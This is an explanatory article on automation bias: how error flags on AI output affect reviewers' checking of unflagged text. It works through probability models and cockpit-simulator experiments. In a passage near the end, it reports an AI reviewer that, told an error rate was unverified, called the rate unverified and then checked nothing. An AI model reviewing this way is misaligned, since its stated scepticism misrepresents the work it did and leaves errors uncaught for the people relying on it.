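# Automation bias and error flags on AI output: what happens to trust in the unflagged parts

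## Flags on AI output and the study of automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. Psychologists named it in the 1990s, in studies of pilots. It is now relevant to newer tools that check an AI system's output and mark passages that may be wrong. Such a mark is a flag, and the tool, model or person that places it is the flagger. Most flaggers mark only a small part of a text, which raises the question of how reviewers treat the rest.

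Suppose a reviewer at a housing charity has to check a ten-sentence AI answer to a tenant's question before it goes out. The tenant's lease is open in another window. The flagger has highlighted sentences three and eight, which are both correct. The only mistake is in sentence six, which isn't highlighted and gives the notice period as one month instead of the two months in the lease. The reviewer checks sentences three and eight against the lease, finds nothing wrong and sends the answer.

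The mistake in sentence six is an unflagged error, meaning one the flagger missed. The reviewer might also have missed it in a copy without flags. One case cannot show whether the flags made a difference, so researchers need a comparison group that reviews the same text without them.

### What flags look like

The most familiar form of flag is the colour highlight. In 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot offered a "Double-check response" button, which compared the statements in an answer with Google Search results. A statement turned green if the search found content likely to be similar and orange if it found content likely to differ. By May 2026, Google's *View related sources from Gemini Apps* described a Sources button for the links that go with a response.

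Gemini's check can mark a sentence green or orange, or leave it uncoloured. *Make clear how well the system can do what it can do*, a page in a Microsoft toolkit for designers, lists these three outcomes and presents the feature as an example of showing uncertainty visually. The lack of colour is easy to misread. Techlicious, a consumer technology site, explained that when the same check in Bard, Gemini's predecessor, left text unhighlighted, Google did not have enough information to evaluate it. Google's help page added that the check skipped some content, such as code and certain tables. An uncoloured sentence had therefore either been searched without a useful result or not been searched at all, so the lack of colour did not mean that the sentence had passed the check.

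Unmarked text is even harder to interpret when a tool flags only suspect passages and does not mark sound ones in green. Sentences that the tool checked and found sound then look the same as sentences it could not assess or never checked.

Other tools use words or shading. A critic model reads another model's output and writes a comment beside a passage, describing the supposed fault in a sentence or two, as in code review. Confidence colours shade each word or sentence by an estimate of how likely it is to be right, so every part is marked and the reviewer has to decide how dark a shade warrants checking. Some checkers work inside the chatbot itself. One Intelligence's *1-i.ai Launches FALCON Verify to Bring Trust, Reliability and Verification* (2026) announced one for ChatGPT and Claude.

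Readers do not always interpret these marks as their designers intended. Augenstein (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, surveyed 1,000 people and ran an experiment with 5,151, using AI answers to gardening, mathematical and medical questions. Indicators of confidence and sources changed people's first impressions of an answer, but the effect disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. Reviewers at work seldom find this out, so their first impression may determine whether they trust the answer. People also had quite different and often vague ideas of what an AI system's "confidence" was, and the absence of a mark is probably even more open to interpretation than a displayed number.

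### Terms for what can go wrong

When the lease reviewer lets sentence six through because nothing drew attention to it, the reviewer makes an omission error. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA on laboratory studies of automated aids, defines this as failing to notice a problem because the aid failed to detect it. The reviewer would make a commission error by trusting the highlight on sentence three and rewriting a correct sentence, even though the lease was open and agreed with the original. Skitka defines this as following an automated directive or warning without verifying it against other available information, or in spite of what that information shows.

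Both kinds of error are automation bias in its original sense. *Automation Bias*, a study of pilots in computerised cockpits by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, describes the errors as the result of using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Later definitions are looser. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a Georgetown University policy study by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, defines automation bias as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system, and stresses cases where people favour its suggestion despite contradictory information. That fits the reviewer who rewrites sentence three. It fits the missed error in sentence six less well, because the reviewer never looked up the lease clause that contradicts it. The cockpit definition is more useful for studying unflagged errors, since it attributes them to the failure to look for information.

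Complacency, which is closely related to automation bias, means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental work, links it to situations where manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. A reviewer with forty more answers to send by five o'clock is complacent in this sense if they check the unflagged sentences less carefully than the flagger's record justifies. The review found complacency and automation bias in both novices and experts. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. The review treats the two as overlapping, with attention central to both.

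Research on alarms also sorts behaviour by whether the alarm is sounding. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer distinguishes two responses to a warning system, compliance and reliance. Compliance is acting as if there is a problem when an alarm or flag appears, as the reviewer does by opening the lease to check sentence three. Reliance is acting as if there is no problem when no alarm appears, as the reviewer does by leaving sentence six alone. "Reliance on silence" is a clearer name for this, because outside alarm research "reliance" covers almost any use of a machine's help. Neither response is an error in itself, and both are sensible with a good flagger.

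According to Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, compliance (acting on an alert) should depend on how often there really is a problem when the alert appears, and reliance (trusting its absence) on how often there really is none when it does not. In principle, neither should affect the other. But Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, found that an aid prone to false alarms reduced both, while an aid prone to misses appeared to reduce only reliance. On that pattern, a reviewer who has just found that flagged sentences are sound may read the unflagged ones with more suspicion.

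Wiczorek and colleagues also give reliance on silence a definition that an experimenter can calculate. It starts from a person's threshold for reporting a problem:

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here H is the share of real problems that the person reports, F is the share of sound items that the person wrongly reports, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A higher c means more reluctance to report. Reliance on silence is c when the aid indicates no problem minus c when there is no aid. In the lease example, the experimenter would measure how readily reviewers call unmarked sentences wrong when other sentences are highlighted, and compare that with a baseline from a copy with no highlights. The measure may not distinguish a reviewer who reads sentence six closely and gives it the benefit of the doubt from one who skips it, because both can have a higher c.

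Researchers who study AI assistance prefer the broad term overreliance. In *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) give the common definition: adopting a system's output when it is wrong, or delegating to the system when that is undesirable. They distinguish overreliance, which is something people do, from trust, which is a state of mind. They also note that researchers often describe overreliance in terms of commission errors. Flags complicate this description because two automated systems are involved. When the reviewer sends out sentence six, they accept a wrong statement from the model that wrote the answer and also make an omission error with respect to the flagger.

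Three rates describe how well a flagger and its reviewer perform. Recall is the share of all errors that the flagger marks, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct items that it marks. The unflagged catch rate is the share of unflagged errors that the reviewer finds. In the lease answer, recall is 0 out of 1, the false alarm rate is 2 out of 9, and the unflagged catch rate is 0 out of 1. Estimating these rates reliably requires many answers with known errors.

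### From cockpits to language models

Automation bias was first studied in aviation because aviation automated early, to reduce human error. By the time of Skitka's report, flight computers were plotting fuel-efficient routes, navigating and watching for faults. Skitka worried that these aids would remove some human errors but create opportunities for new ones, and she saw the same prospect in nuclear power plants and medical diagnosis. Research on clinical decision support, software that gives doctors reminders or advice about a patient, later took up these ideas. Wiczorek and colleagues drew on a 2009 study of physicians' responses to clinical reminders for the principle that measuring compliance and reliance requires a baseline without cues.

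Studies of people working with AI advice multiplied around 2020, according to Ibrahim and colleagues. Most used models that predict a single label. The AI gave its advice, the person made the final decision, and the experimenter counted how often the person accepted the advice or switched to it. The few studies of reliance on language models mostly used true-or-false judgments of factual statements. This method is poorly suited to a ten-sentence answer, because language model output can be partly correct. The lease reviewer who sends the whole answer was right to rely on nine of the sentences and wrong to rely on the other.

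The EU AI Act also names automation bias. Its *Article 14*, published online by the European Commission, obliges providers of high-risk AI systems to enable the people overseeing them to remain aware of the bias. That duty does not apply yet, because an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk obligations, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk systems in Annex III of the Act and from 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI embedded in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, objects that the focus on providers does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. Awareness also looks like a weak remedy if the 2010 review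 is right that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias.

### Trust, checking and the total number of errors

Arguments about flags often conflate three questions: whether trust in the unflagged text rises, whether people check it less, and whether more errors get through overall. In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) argue that the word "over-reliance" can mislead about why operators miss problems when an alerting system gives no alert, because it suggests excessive trust and operators can miss problems for other reasons.

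Researchers can measure trust by asking people how likely an unmarked sentence is to be right. When warnings on some items make people believe the unmarked ones more, this is called the implied truth effect. Some increase in belief may be reasonable, because a flagger that marks a good part of the errors leaves fewer among the unmarked sentences. Researchers can use probability theory to calculate how many fewer.

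Checking can be measured through behaviour, such as reading time, eye movements or how often a reviewer opens the lease. It can fall while trust stays the same. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people also rely on systems to save time or reduce their workload. Skitka's students underestimated how reliable their monitoring aid was, but still missed more of the events it failed to signal than students without an aid did.

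The overall count depends on the flagger as much as on the reviewer. Write R for recall, k for the share of flagged errors that the reviewer puts right and u for the unflagged catch rate. The share of errors caught is then

R × k + (1 − R) × u

A reviewer who neglects the unflagged text can still miss fewer errors in total, provided the flagger catches enough of them. Skitka's aided students performed better overall than the unaided ones. In an invented example, a reviewer finds 50 of 100 errors without flags. With flags, the reviewer fixes every correctly flagged error but catches only 25 per cent of the rest. If the flagger's recall is 60 per cent, the reviewer catches 60 flagged errors and 10 of the remaining 40, for a total of 70. If recall is 20 per cent, the reviewer catches 20 flagged errors and 20 of the remaining 80, for a total of 40, which is worse than working without flags. The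 break-even point is a recall of one third. A full count would also subtract the damage from commission errors, such as correct sentences that the reviewer makes wrong because they were flagged.

The drop from 50 to 25 per cent in this example does not by itself prove that the reviewer became careless, because the errors that a flagger misses may be subtle ones that people also tend to miss. A fair test compares how often reviewers with and without flags catch the same unflagged errors. Skitka compared the two groups of students in this way, using the same unannounced events for both.

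## What a missing flag should mean

Some extra trust in unflagged text is reasonable when the flagger is fairly accurate. The right amount depends mostly on how many errors the flagger misses.

### The error rate in unmarked text

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that an unmarked sentence is wrong:

P(error | no flag) = b(1 − R) / [b(1 − R) + (1 − b)(1 − f)]

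Here b is the share of sentences that are wrong, R is recall and f is the false alarm rate. The numerator is the share of all sentences that are wrong and unflagged. The denominator adds the share that are correct and unflagged.

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 sentences are wrong, and the flagger has a recall of 80 per cent and a false alarm rate of 10 per cent. It marks 80 of the wrong sentences and 90 of the 900 correct ones, leaving 830 unmarked sentences, of which 20 are wrong. The error rate in the unmarked text is 2.4 per cent, compared with 10 per cent in the whole text. Pennycook and colleagues use the same kind of inference in their model of the implied truth effect.

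A small risk per sentence adds up over a whole answer. If an answer has eight unmarked sentences and errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them is wrong is about 18 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for eight sentences that no flagger has screened. The risk per sentence also depends on how many errors the original text contains. If 300 of the 1,000 sentences were wrong, the same flagger would leave 60 errors among 690 unmarked sentences, or 8.7 per cent.

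Other flaggers would do better or worse on the original 1,000 sentences:

| Recall | False alarm rate | Number of flags | Flags that are right | Unmarked sentences that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 170 | 47% | 2.4% |
| 80% | 30% | 350 | 23% | 3.1% |
| 40% | 10% | 130 | 31% | 6.9% |
| 10% | 10% | 100 | 10% | 10% |

The flagger in the bottom row does no better than chance, and the lack of a flag from it means nothing.

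### How much compliance and reliance are right

By the standard in Meyer's analysis of warnings, a reviewer's compliance with flags should depend on the share of flags that are right (the positive predictive value), and their reliance on the absence of a flag should depend on the share of unmarked sentences that are correct (the negative predictive value). For the flagger in the top row, these values are 47 and 97.6 per cent, so a reviewer should treat a flag as about as likely to be right as wrong, and an unmarked sentence as very probably correct.

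If the false alarm rate triples from 10 to 30 per cent, the share of flags that are right falls by half, but the error rate in unflagged text rises only slightly. The reviewer should take each flag less seriously and trust unflagged sentences almost as much as before. If recall falls from 80 to 40 per cent instead, the error rate in unflagged text nearly triples, and the reviewer should trust that text much less.

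People do not always keep to this standard. In Dixon and colleagues' experiment, false alarms made participants rely less on the absence of an alarm, as well as on the alarms themselves. Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton, in *A Process Model of Trust in Automation*, found that students made about as many unprompted checks with an aid that caught two thirds of events as with one that caught nine tenths. But each check took almost no time or effort, and nobody told the students which events the aid had missed.

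In *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, Meyer and Kuchar (2020) use signal detection theory to work out how much a person should respond to a flag or its absence. In this theory, a person calls an item faulty once the evidence against it passes a threshold. The threshold is a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the item is faulty than if it is sound. Without an aid, the base rate of errors and the harm from each of the two possible mistakes determine the best threshold. The person should multiply that threshold by f/R when the item is flagged and by (1 − f)/(1 − R) when it is not.

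If a flagging tool has a recall of 80 per cent and a false alarm rate of 10 per cent, a reviewer should need 4.5 times as much evidence as usual to call an unflagged sentence wrong, and an eighth as much to call a flagged one wrong. If recall is only 40 per cent and the false alarm rate is unchanged, a missing flag should raise the threshold by a factor of just 1.5. These factors don't depend on the reviewer's skill or on how serious a mistake would be.

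Meyer and Kuchar also propose measuring trust as the distance between a person's two thresholds, on a logarithmic scale, divided by the optimal distance. A ratio above 1 means too much trust, and a ratio below 1 means too little. In their calculations, someone who over-trusts an aid less accurate than they are can do worse than they would alone, while someone who under-trusts it loses only the small benefit it offered. Their review of earlier experiments found that people gave too much weight to useless aids and too little to good ones.

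### When flags do net harm

Flags do net harm, in the sense of letting more errors through, when

R × k + (1 − R) × u < h

The left side is the share of errors caught with flags, calculated earlier, and h is the share the same reviewer would catch unaided.

Suppose a reviewer finds 50 of 100 errors unaided and corrects 90 per cent of the errors that a flagger marks. If the flagger's recall is 80 per cent, the reviewer corrects 72 errors even after ignoring all the unmarked text. If recall is 40 per cent, the reviewer corrects only 36 flagged errors and must find 14 of the other 60 to match the unaided score. At that recall, flags do harm if the reviewer catches less than about 23 per cent of the unflagged errors. On these figures, a flagger with a recall above 56 per cent cannot do net harm, however careless it makes people about the rest.

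A much smaller drop than from 50 to 23 per cent in the catch rate for unflagged errors would cause net harm if the flagger and the reviewer tended to miss the same errors. Suppose the flagger with 40 per cent recall marks the easy errors, of which reviewers would catch 80 per cent unaided, and misses the hard ones, of which they would catch 30 per cent. Unaided reviewers would still catch 50 of 100 errors, 32 easy and 18 hard. Flags raise the number of easy errors caught only from 32 to 36, so reviewers lose the whole benefit if they find 14 hard errors instead of 18. A fall in the unflagged catch rate from 30 to below 23 per cent is therefore enough for net harm.

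Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, analyse this problem for breast X-rays on which a computer marks suspicious features. If the reader and the computer examine the films separately, the share of cancers that both miss is

(1 − R) × (1 − h) + covariance

The covariance measures how far the cases that are hard for the computer are also hard for the reader. In the example with easy and hard errors, the flagger and the reviewer would both miss 30 of the 100 errors if their failures were independent. They actually miss 42 in common, because reviewers working alone miss 70 per cent of the 60 errors that the flagger misses. The covariance accounts for the 12 additional errors.

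The covariance can also be negative, which makes a mediocre flagger more useful. If the errors it marks are ones that people usually overlook, reviewers alone might catch 20 per cent of them and 70 per cent of the rest. Flags would then add 28 catches, and the catch rate for unflagged errors would have to fall from 70 to 23 per cent before the flags reduced the total caught. In an example from Strigini and colleagues, which uses invented but realistic figures, nine cancers in ten are easy to detect, and the computer misses 7 per cent of the easy ones and 41 per cent of the difficult ones. Cutting its misses on easy cancers tenfold lowers the overall share of missed cancers only from 18.9 to 18.7 per cent. The same improvement on difficult cancers lowers it to 17.1 per cent.

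In the example with easy and hard errors, reviewers would catch 90 per cent of the flagged errors and 30 per cent of the unflagged ones even if they neglected nothing. Strigini and colleagues warn against attributing such a gap in X-ray results to the computer's marks.

### When checking less is efficient

Counting errors leaves out the reviewer's time. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking as a search in which the chance of having found an existing error after V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ). Here κ is the average time it takes to find an error. If a repair takes r minutes and a missed error costs c minutes later on, checking is worthwhile only when the error rate q is above

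q† = κ / (c − r)

When the error rate q is above the break-even rate q†, the best checking time is κ × ln(q/q†). In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, a repair takes 10 minutes and a missed error loses 600 minutes, so the break-even rate is about 0.85 per cent.

An example is a set of 1,000 one-page briefs, 100 of which contain an error, and a flagger that marks whole briefs with 80 per cent recall and a 10 per cent false alarm rate. Without the flagger, a reviewer should spend about 12 minutes on each brief. With it, only 2.4 per cent of unflagged briefs contain an error, and the best checking time for them falls to about 5 minutes. The reviewer then catches 65 per cent of the errors in those briefs, down from 92 per cent. This reviewer has judged the flagger correctly and wasted no time, so a fall in the unflagged catch rate does not by itself show excess trust.

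Whether to check unmarked briefs depends heavily on how much harm a missed error does. With these figures, it makes sense to leave them unchecked if the harm is equivalent to losing less than about three and a half hours of work, and to check them if it is greater. The person who saves time by not checking is often not the one harmed by the error. The lease reviewer finishes the queue by five o'clock, but the tenant who gives one month's notice instead of two may owe an extra month's rent. Skipping the check may therefore save the reviewer time but do more harm than good overall.

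When the error rate is well above break-even, underestimating it wastes more time than overestimating it. Lijo calculates that a reviewer who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are loses 33.5 minutes per task, including time lost later to missed errors, compared with 7 minutes for one who thinks they are ten times more common.

The errors that a flagger leaves unmarked may also take longer to find. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a model of how workers use AI, early checking finds the obvious errors, while deeper checking means recalculating results or consulting an expert. If the average search in the example took 15 minutes instead of 5, the break-even error rate would rise to 2.5 per cent. Checking the unmarked briefs would then no longer be worthwhile, even at 600 minutes per missed error, although nobody else is likely to catch the errors in them.

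Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated selective checking in SNAP, the US food assistance programme, where staff cannot double-check every detail of every case before paying benefits. The simulated AI flagged 80 per cent of the errors visible in the case files, and 80 per cent of its flags were right. In the simulation, reviewers checked all the flags first, then unflagged cases, starting with those that a statistical risk model rated most likely to contain an error. They never searched a flagged case for further errors. Using the risk model alone cost about seven times as much as combining it with the AI's flags.

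The simulation assumes a level of AI performance, so it cannot show that a real flagger would save as much. Its 80 per cent recall also applies only to errors that leave a trace in the file. If an applicant never mentions a job, the documents contain nothing to flag. A reviewer who applied that figure to all errors would trust the unflagged cases too much.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates how often people in a flight simulation should look at each task when one is automated. Unlike in some other models, the best pattern was the same however reliable the automation was. Whether checking less counts as complacency therefore depends on the task as well as on how reliable the flagger has been.

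### Telling excess trust from lost attention

Trust in unmarked text is warranted when the reviewer's estimate of its error rate is about right. A reviewer who puts the rate at 0.5 per cent when it is 2.4 per cent trusts the text too much. But a reviewer who puts it at 2.4 per cent or higher can still miss errors because the flags draw attention to other passages. Skitka's students seem closer to the second reviewer, since they underestimated their aid's reliability and still missed more of the events it failed to signal.

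The simplest way to separate these explanations is to ask reviewers how many unmarked sentences they think are wrong, and to record which ones they check against a source. Their corrections can also help. Suppose that without flags a reviewer catches 50 per cent of errors (H) and calls 5 per cent of correct sentences wrong (F). With flags, the reviewer catches only 25 per cent of the unflagged errors. If the reviewer is skipping half of the unmarked sentences, F should also fall by half, to 2.5 per cent. If the reviewer still reads everything but demands stronger evidence, F should fall further, to about 1 per cent. In signal detection terms, skipping lowers the reviewer's sensitivity, d′ = z(H) − z(F), while demanding more evidence raises only the threshold c. An experimenter would need a very large number of sentences to tell 1 per cent from 2.5, so recording what reviewers looked at is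 usually more practical.

For a reviewer who does read everything, Meyer and Kuchar's formulas also give the rise in c that a flagger justifies, as ln[(1 − f)/(1 − R)] divided by d′. With a false alarm rate of 10 per cent, a flagger with 80 per cent recall would justify a rise of 0.91, and one with 40 per cent recall a rise of only 0.25. The careful reader in this example has raised c by 0.67, so this caution about calling unmarked sentences wrong would be reasonable with the better flagger but excessive with the worse one.

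Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, make a related distinction for AI advice in general. They object to defining appropriate reliance as accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice, because even a perfectly rational person sometimes accepts wrong advice. Instead, they measure how far people fall short of an ideal decision-maker with the same information. Part of the shortfall comes from following the advice too often or too seldom overall, and the rest from following it in the wrong cases. With flags, the first would be accepting too many unmarked sentences, and the second would be accepting a reasonable number but questioning the wrong ones.

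Excess trust and lost attention can also occur together, since a reviewer who expects few errors has little reason to look for them. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked AI-drafted briefs that each contained nine figures from company filings. Thirty per cent of the drafts contained an error. The reviewer let no errors through when the prompt gave the true rate. When the prompt gave the rate as 3 per cent, it looked up about seven fewer figures per brief, and 22.5 per cent of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Under the costs set in the prompt, a full check was worthwhile only if the error rate was above 4.5 per cent, so skipping it was sensible given the stated rate.

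The AI corrected the wrong figure in every review where it looked up a line that exposed the error, so it missed errors only when it didn't look. When Lijo added an instruction to treat the stated error rate as unverified, in 26 of 40 reviews the AI called the rate unverified and then checked nothing. This is a reason to record what reviewers check as well as what they say they believe, although the experiment is not direct evidence about people.

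## Laboratory experiments with alarms and cockpit aids

Simulators gave researchers their first good evidence on how people treat events that an automated aid does not announce, because experimenters can choose exactly which events the aid will miss.

### Events the aid failed to announce

In the experiment Skitka ran with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, 80 undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes on a desktop computer. Their most demanding task was using a joystick to keep a symbol for their aircraft lined up with a moving target circle. They also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone. A gauge in the red zone returned to normal after ten seconds if the student did nothing.

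Half of the students had a monitoring aid, which displayed a message about each event and recommended a response. Over the 100 events of a session, the aid was right 88 times. It failed to announce six events, and in six other cases it gave a directive that the gauges or the map contradicted. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could fail in both ways, and told them that the gauges and the map were always accurate. These are the average numbers of correct responses:

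| What the aid did | Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced the event correctly | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Failed to announce it | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong directive | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The students without the aid received no directives, so none misled them in the six cases in the third row. Their score for those cases is derived from Skitka's totals.

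Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the unannounced events, compared with 3 per cent for students without it. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), a press account of the published paper, gives the same figures. Skitka writes in her discussion that the aided students were 65 per cent accurate on these events, but her average of 2.44 misses out of six is 59 per cent correct.

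In the terms used for flags, the unflagged catch rate was 59 per cent with the aid and 97 per cent without it. Having the aid made the students worse at watching their instruments. The difference can't be explained by the aid missing the same difficult cases that people miss, because the unannounced events were evidently easy to notice.

The wrong directives led to errors even more often. Students followed 65 per cent of them, although a look at the gauges or the map would have shown the mistake. Only one student followed none, and almost a quarter followed all six.

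On balance the aid still helped. With it, the average student gave about 11 more correct responses on the events it announced correctly, but about two fewer on the unannounced events and four fewer on the wrong directives. If the students had behaved the same way with an aid that gave no wrong directives but missed more events, I calculate that it would have stopped helping once it missed about a quarter of them. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites other research with a similar finding, that an aid may leave people worse off than no aid once its reliability falls below 70 to 75 per cent. My calculation would be too simple for a real aid, though, because people watch more closely when they know that an aid misses a lot.

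The students missed the unannounced events even though they underestimated the aid. It announced 94 per cent of events, but on average they thought it announced only 81 per cent. According to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, people often underestimate how reliable an imperfect aid is, yet still rely on it to save mental effort for other tasks.

In Skitka's experiment, however, the students with the aid tracked no more accurately than those without it, and they found the session just as difficult. Checking less can be efficient when it frees time for something useful, but there was no sign of that here.

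Students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map tended to miss more unannounced events (r = 0.44) and follow more wrong directives (r = 0.66). They rated the aid after flying, so those who had relied on it may simply have been describing what they did.

The results on perceived reliability are harder to interpret. Skitka writes that the students who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors. But she measured perceived reliability by asking how often the aid failed, and those estimates correlated negatively with errors. That would mean the students who thought the aid *least* reliable made the fewest errors, which is also more plausible.

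Aviation Today, which interviewed Skitka, compares the off-loading of responsibility to social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group than alone, with the computer as another member of the team. In a follow-up with 144 students, some flew alone and others in pairs, all with the aid. On average, they missed 1.85 of six events and followed 3.25 of six wrong directives, and having a partner made no significant difference to either number. The partner also had multiplication problems to solve, so neither member of a pair could watch the instruments full-time.

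### Errors by professional pilots

Professional pilots make the same kinds of error as undergraduates with ten minutes of practice. In one set of trials described by Aviation Today, pilots flew a simulator with displays very similar to those of a Boeing 747-400. Beforehand, they were reminded that five other indicators could help them recognise an engine fire. When the alerting system then displayed a false fire message, virtually all of them shut down an engine.

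In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. They knew the right rule but had not followed it. Similarly, a reviewer may say that unflagged sentences need checking too, yet not check them.

Mosier and colleagues found that pilots of computerised cockpits, when explaining their decisions, were likely to "remember" cues that they expected to see but that had not been present. If reviewers do the same, they may sincerely report checks they never made, which is another reason to record what they look at.

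Equipment can also affect a decision without giving a false message. In *Electronic Checklists*, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) used a simulated engine shutdown to study cockpit checklists, and warned that electronic systems that track skipped items might solve some problems but create others. Aviation Today reports a simulation in which 75 per cent of crews with equipment that automatically sensed the aircraft's state shut down an engine, compared with 25 per cent of pilots with traditional paper checklists.

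The pilot trials are weaker evidence about events the aid does not announce. The false fire message led to commission errors, and Aviation Today says Skitka's student experiment was the first to directly compare cockpit tasks with and without a computer aid. The earlier trials therefore show that professionals make these errors, but not how many more events an aid causes them to miss.

### Separating false alarms from misses

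Skitka's aid both missed events and gave wrong directives, so her experiment cannot show how each kind of failure affects people. Dixon and colleagues studied the two separately. They gave 32 students a joystick tracking task and a gauge that took some mental arithmetic to read. The students had to press a key if the needle had left a safe range, such as 5,500 plus or minus 800. After 20 practice trials, they completed 80 scored trials of 30 seconds each, and the gauge left the safe range in half of them.

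Eight students had no aid, and eight had a spoken alert that was always right. Another eight had an alert that never missed a failure but sounded in 32 of the 40 trials with no failure. The last eight had an alert that never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Both imperfect aids were right in 60 per cent of trials. The experimenters told the students which kind of mistake to expect, and the screen flashed green or red after each trial to show whether their response was correct.

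False alarms made the students slower to comply. When an alert was genuine, students responded in 0.41 seconds with the perfect aid and 0.37 seconds with the miss-prone aid. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid took 1.69 seconds, longer than the 0.91 seconds that students with no aid took to respond to the same failures. Those with the false-alarm-prone aid agreed with 93 per cent of the true alarms but only 35 per cent of the false ones, so they seem to have checked the gauge before answering.

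Dixon and colleagues measured reliance on silence by students' tracking error on the joystick task in the seconds before any failure or alert. A student who trusts a silent aid can ignore the gauge and concentrate on tracking. Tracking error averaged 243 with the false-alarm-prone aid and 182 with the miss-prone aid. Dixon and colleagues report 131 for the perfect aid and 98 for no aid, but they also write that the perfect aid seemed to improve tracking, so they probably swapped those two figures. Either way, tracking was worse with the imperfect aids than with the perfect aid or no aid.

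This is surprising for the aid with false alarms. It never missed a failure, so the best strategy was to ignore the gauge until an alert sounded. But the students apparently kept checking it. In trials with no alert and no failure, they tracked significantly worse than students with the perfect aid. Misses reduced only reliance on the aid's silence, although some other experiments have found that they also reduce compliance slightly.

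The students with the miss-prone aid caught 95 per cent of the failures it missed, far above the 59 per cent in Skitka's experiment. The most likely reason is that their aid missed far more often. Skitka's aid missed 6 events in 100, so people watching the gauges seldom found one it had missed. Dixon's aid missed four failures in five, and the students knew about this weakness and saw the result of every trial. An aid with low recall need not lead people to neglect what it leaves unflagged if they know that its recall is low.

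The extra watching had drawbacks. Students with the miss-prone aid tracked less accurately and reported a failure in 18 per cent of the trials in which the aid was correctly silent, compared with 8 per cent for students with the false-alarm-prone aid. Overall, the false-alarm-prone aid impaired performance more. Students who had it distinguished failures from normal readings less well than students with no aid (d′ was 2.04 compared with 3.03), while the drop to 2.61 with the miss-prone aid was not statistically significant.

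Dixon and colleagues suggest several reasons why false alarms might reduce reliance on an aid's silence. People notice a false alarm as soon as they check it, but they may not notice a miss until the end of the trial, if at all. Someone who keeps meeting false alarms may conclude that the aid is bad in general, without distinguishing false alarms from misses. The frequent alerts may also have interrupted tracking, or the students may have looked at the gauge in advance to judge the next alert faster. Dixon and colleagues think this last explanation fits less well because responses became slower.

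General distrust is a plausible explanation, but the experiment didn't measure trust. *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence* (2016), a doctoral dissertation, argues that false alarms reduce compliance by reducing trust. Skitka's students underestimated their aid, which is a reason to doubt that trust plays the same role when people rely on an aid's silence.

### Where people look when an aid is quiet

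In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) recorded eye movements, which show more directly than tracking error whether someone is watching a gauge. Their 39 student pilots flew a simulated drone, searched the ground for targets and watched gauges for system failures, of which there were ten. As in the later experiment with 32 students, some pilots had no aid, some had a perfect one and the rest had one of two imperfect aids. One imperfect aid gave three false alarms and missed one failure, and the other gave one false alarm and missed three.

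The first column of numbers below covers quiet periods, when the pilots were flying and searching and had no failure to deal with. The other two columns cover busy periods, when they were also inspecting a target.

| Aid | Looking time spent on the gauges | Delay before looking at the gauges | Failures detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 19 s after the failure | 92% |
| Perfect | 5.7% | 4.5 s after the alert | 100% |
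| Prone to false alarms | 11.3% | 16 s after the alert | 42% |
| Prone to misses | 18.6% | 4.0 s after the alert | 58% |

Pilots with the perfect aid spent less than half as much of their time looking at the gauges as pilots with no aid did, and more of it looking at the window where targets appeared. They were relying directly on the aid's silence, which was the right thing to do because the aid was perfect.

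Pilots with the miss-prone aid looked at the gauges more than pilots with no aid, but they did not detect more failures as a result. False alarms also kept pilots looking at the gauges. Pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid spent about twice as much time on them as those with the perfect aid, even though their aid missed only one failure. After an alert, they were nearly as slow to look at the gauges as pilots who had no alerts, and then spent about another 7.5 seconds examining them before responding.

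These results support the idea that false alarms lead people to check more for themselves, but the extra checking did not improve detection. In busy periods, pilots did worse with either imperfect aid than with no aid. Each group had only about ten pilots, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

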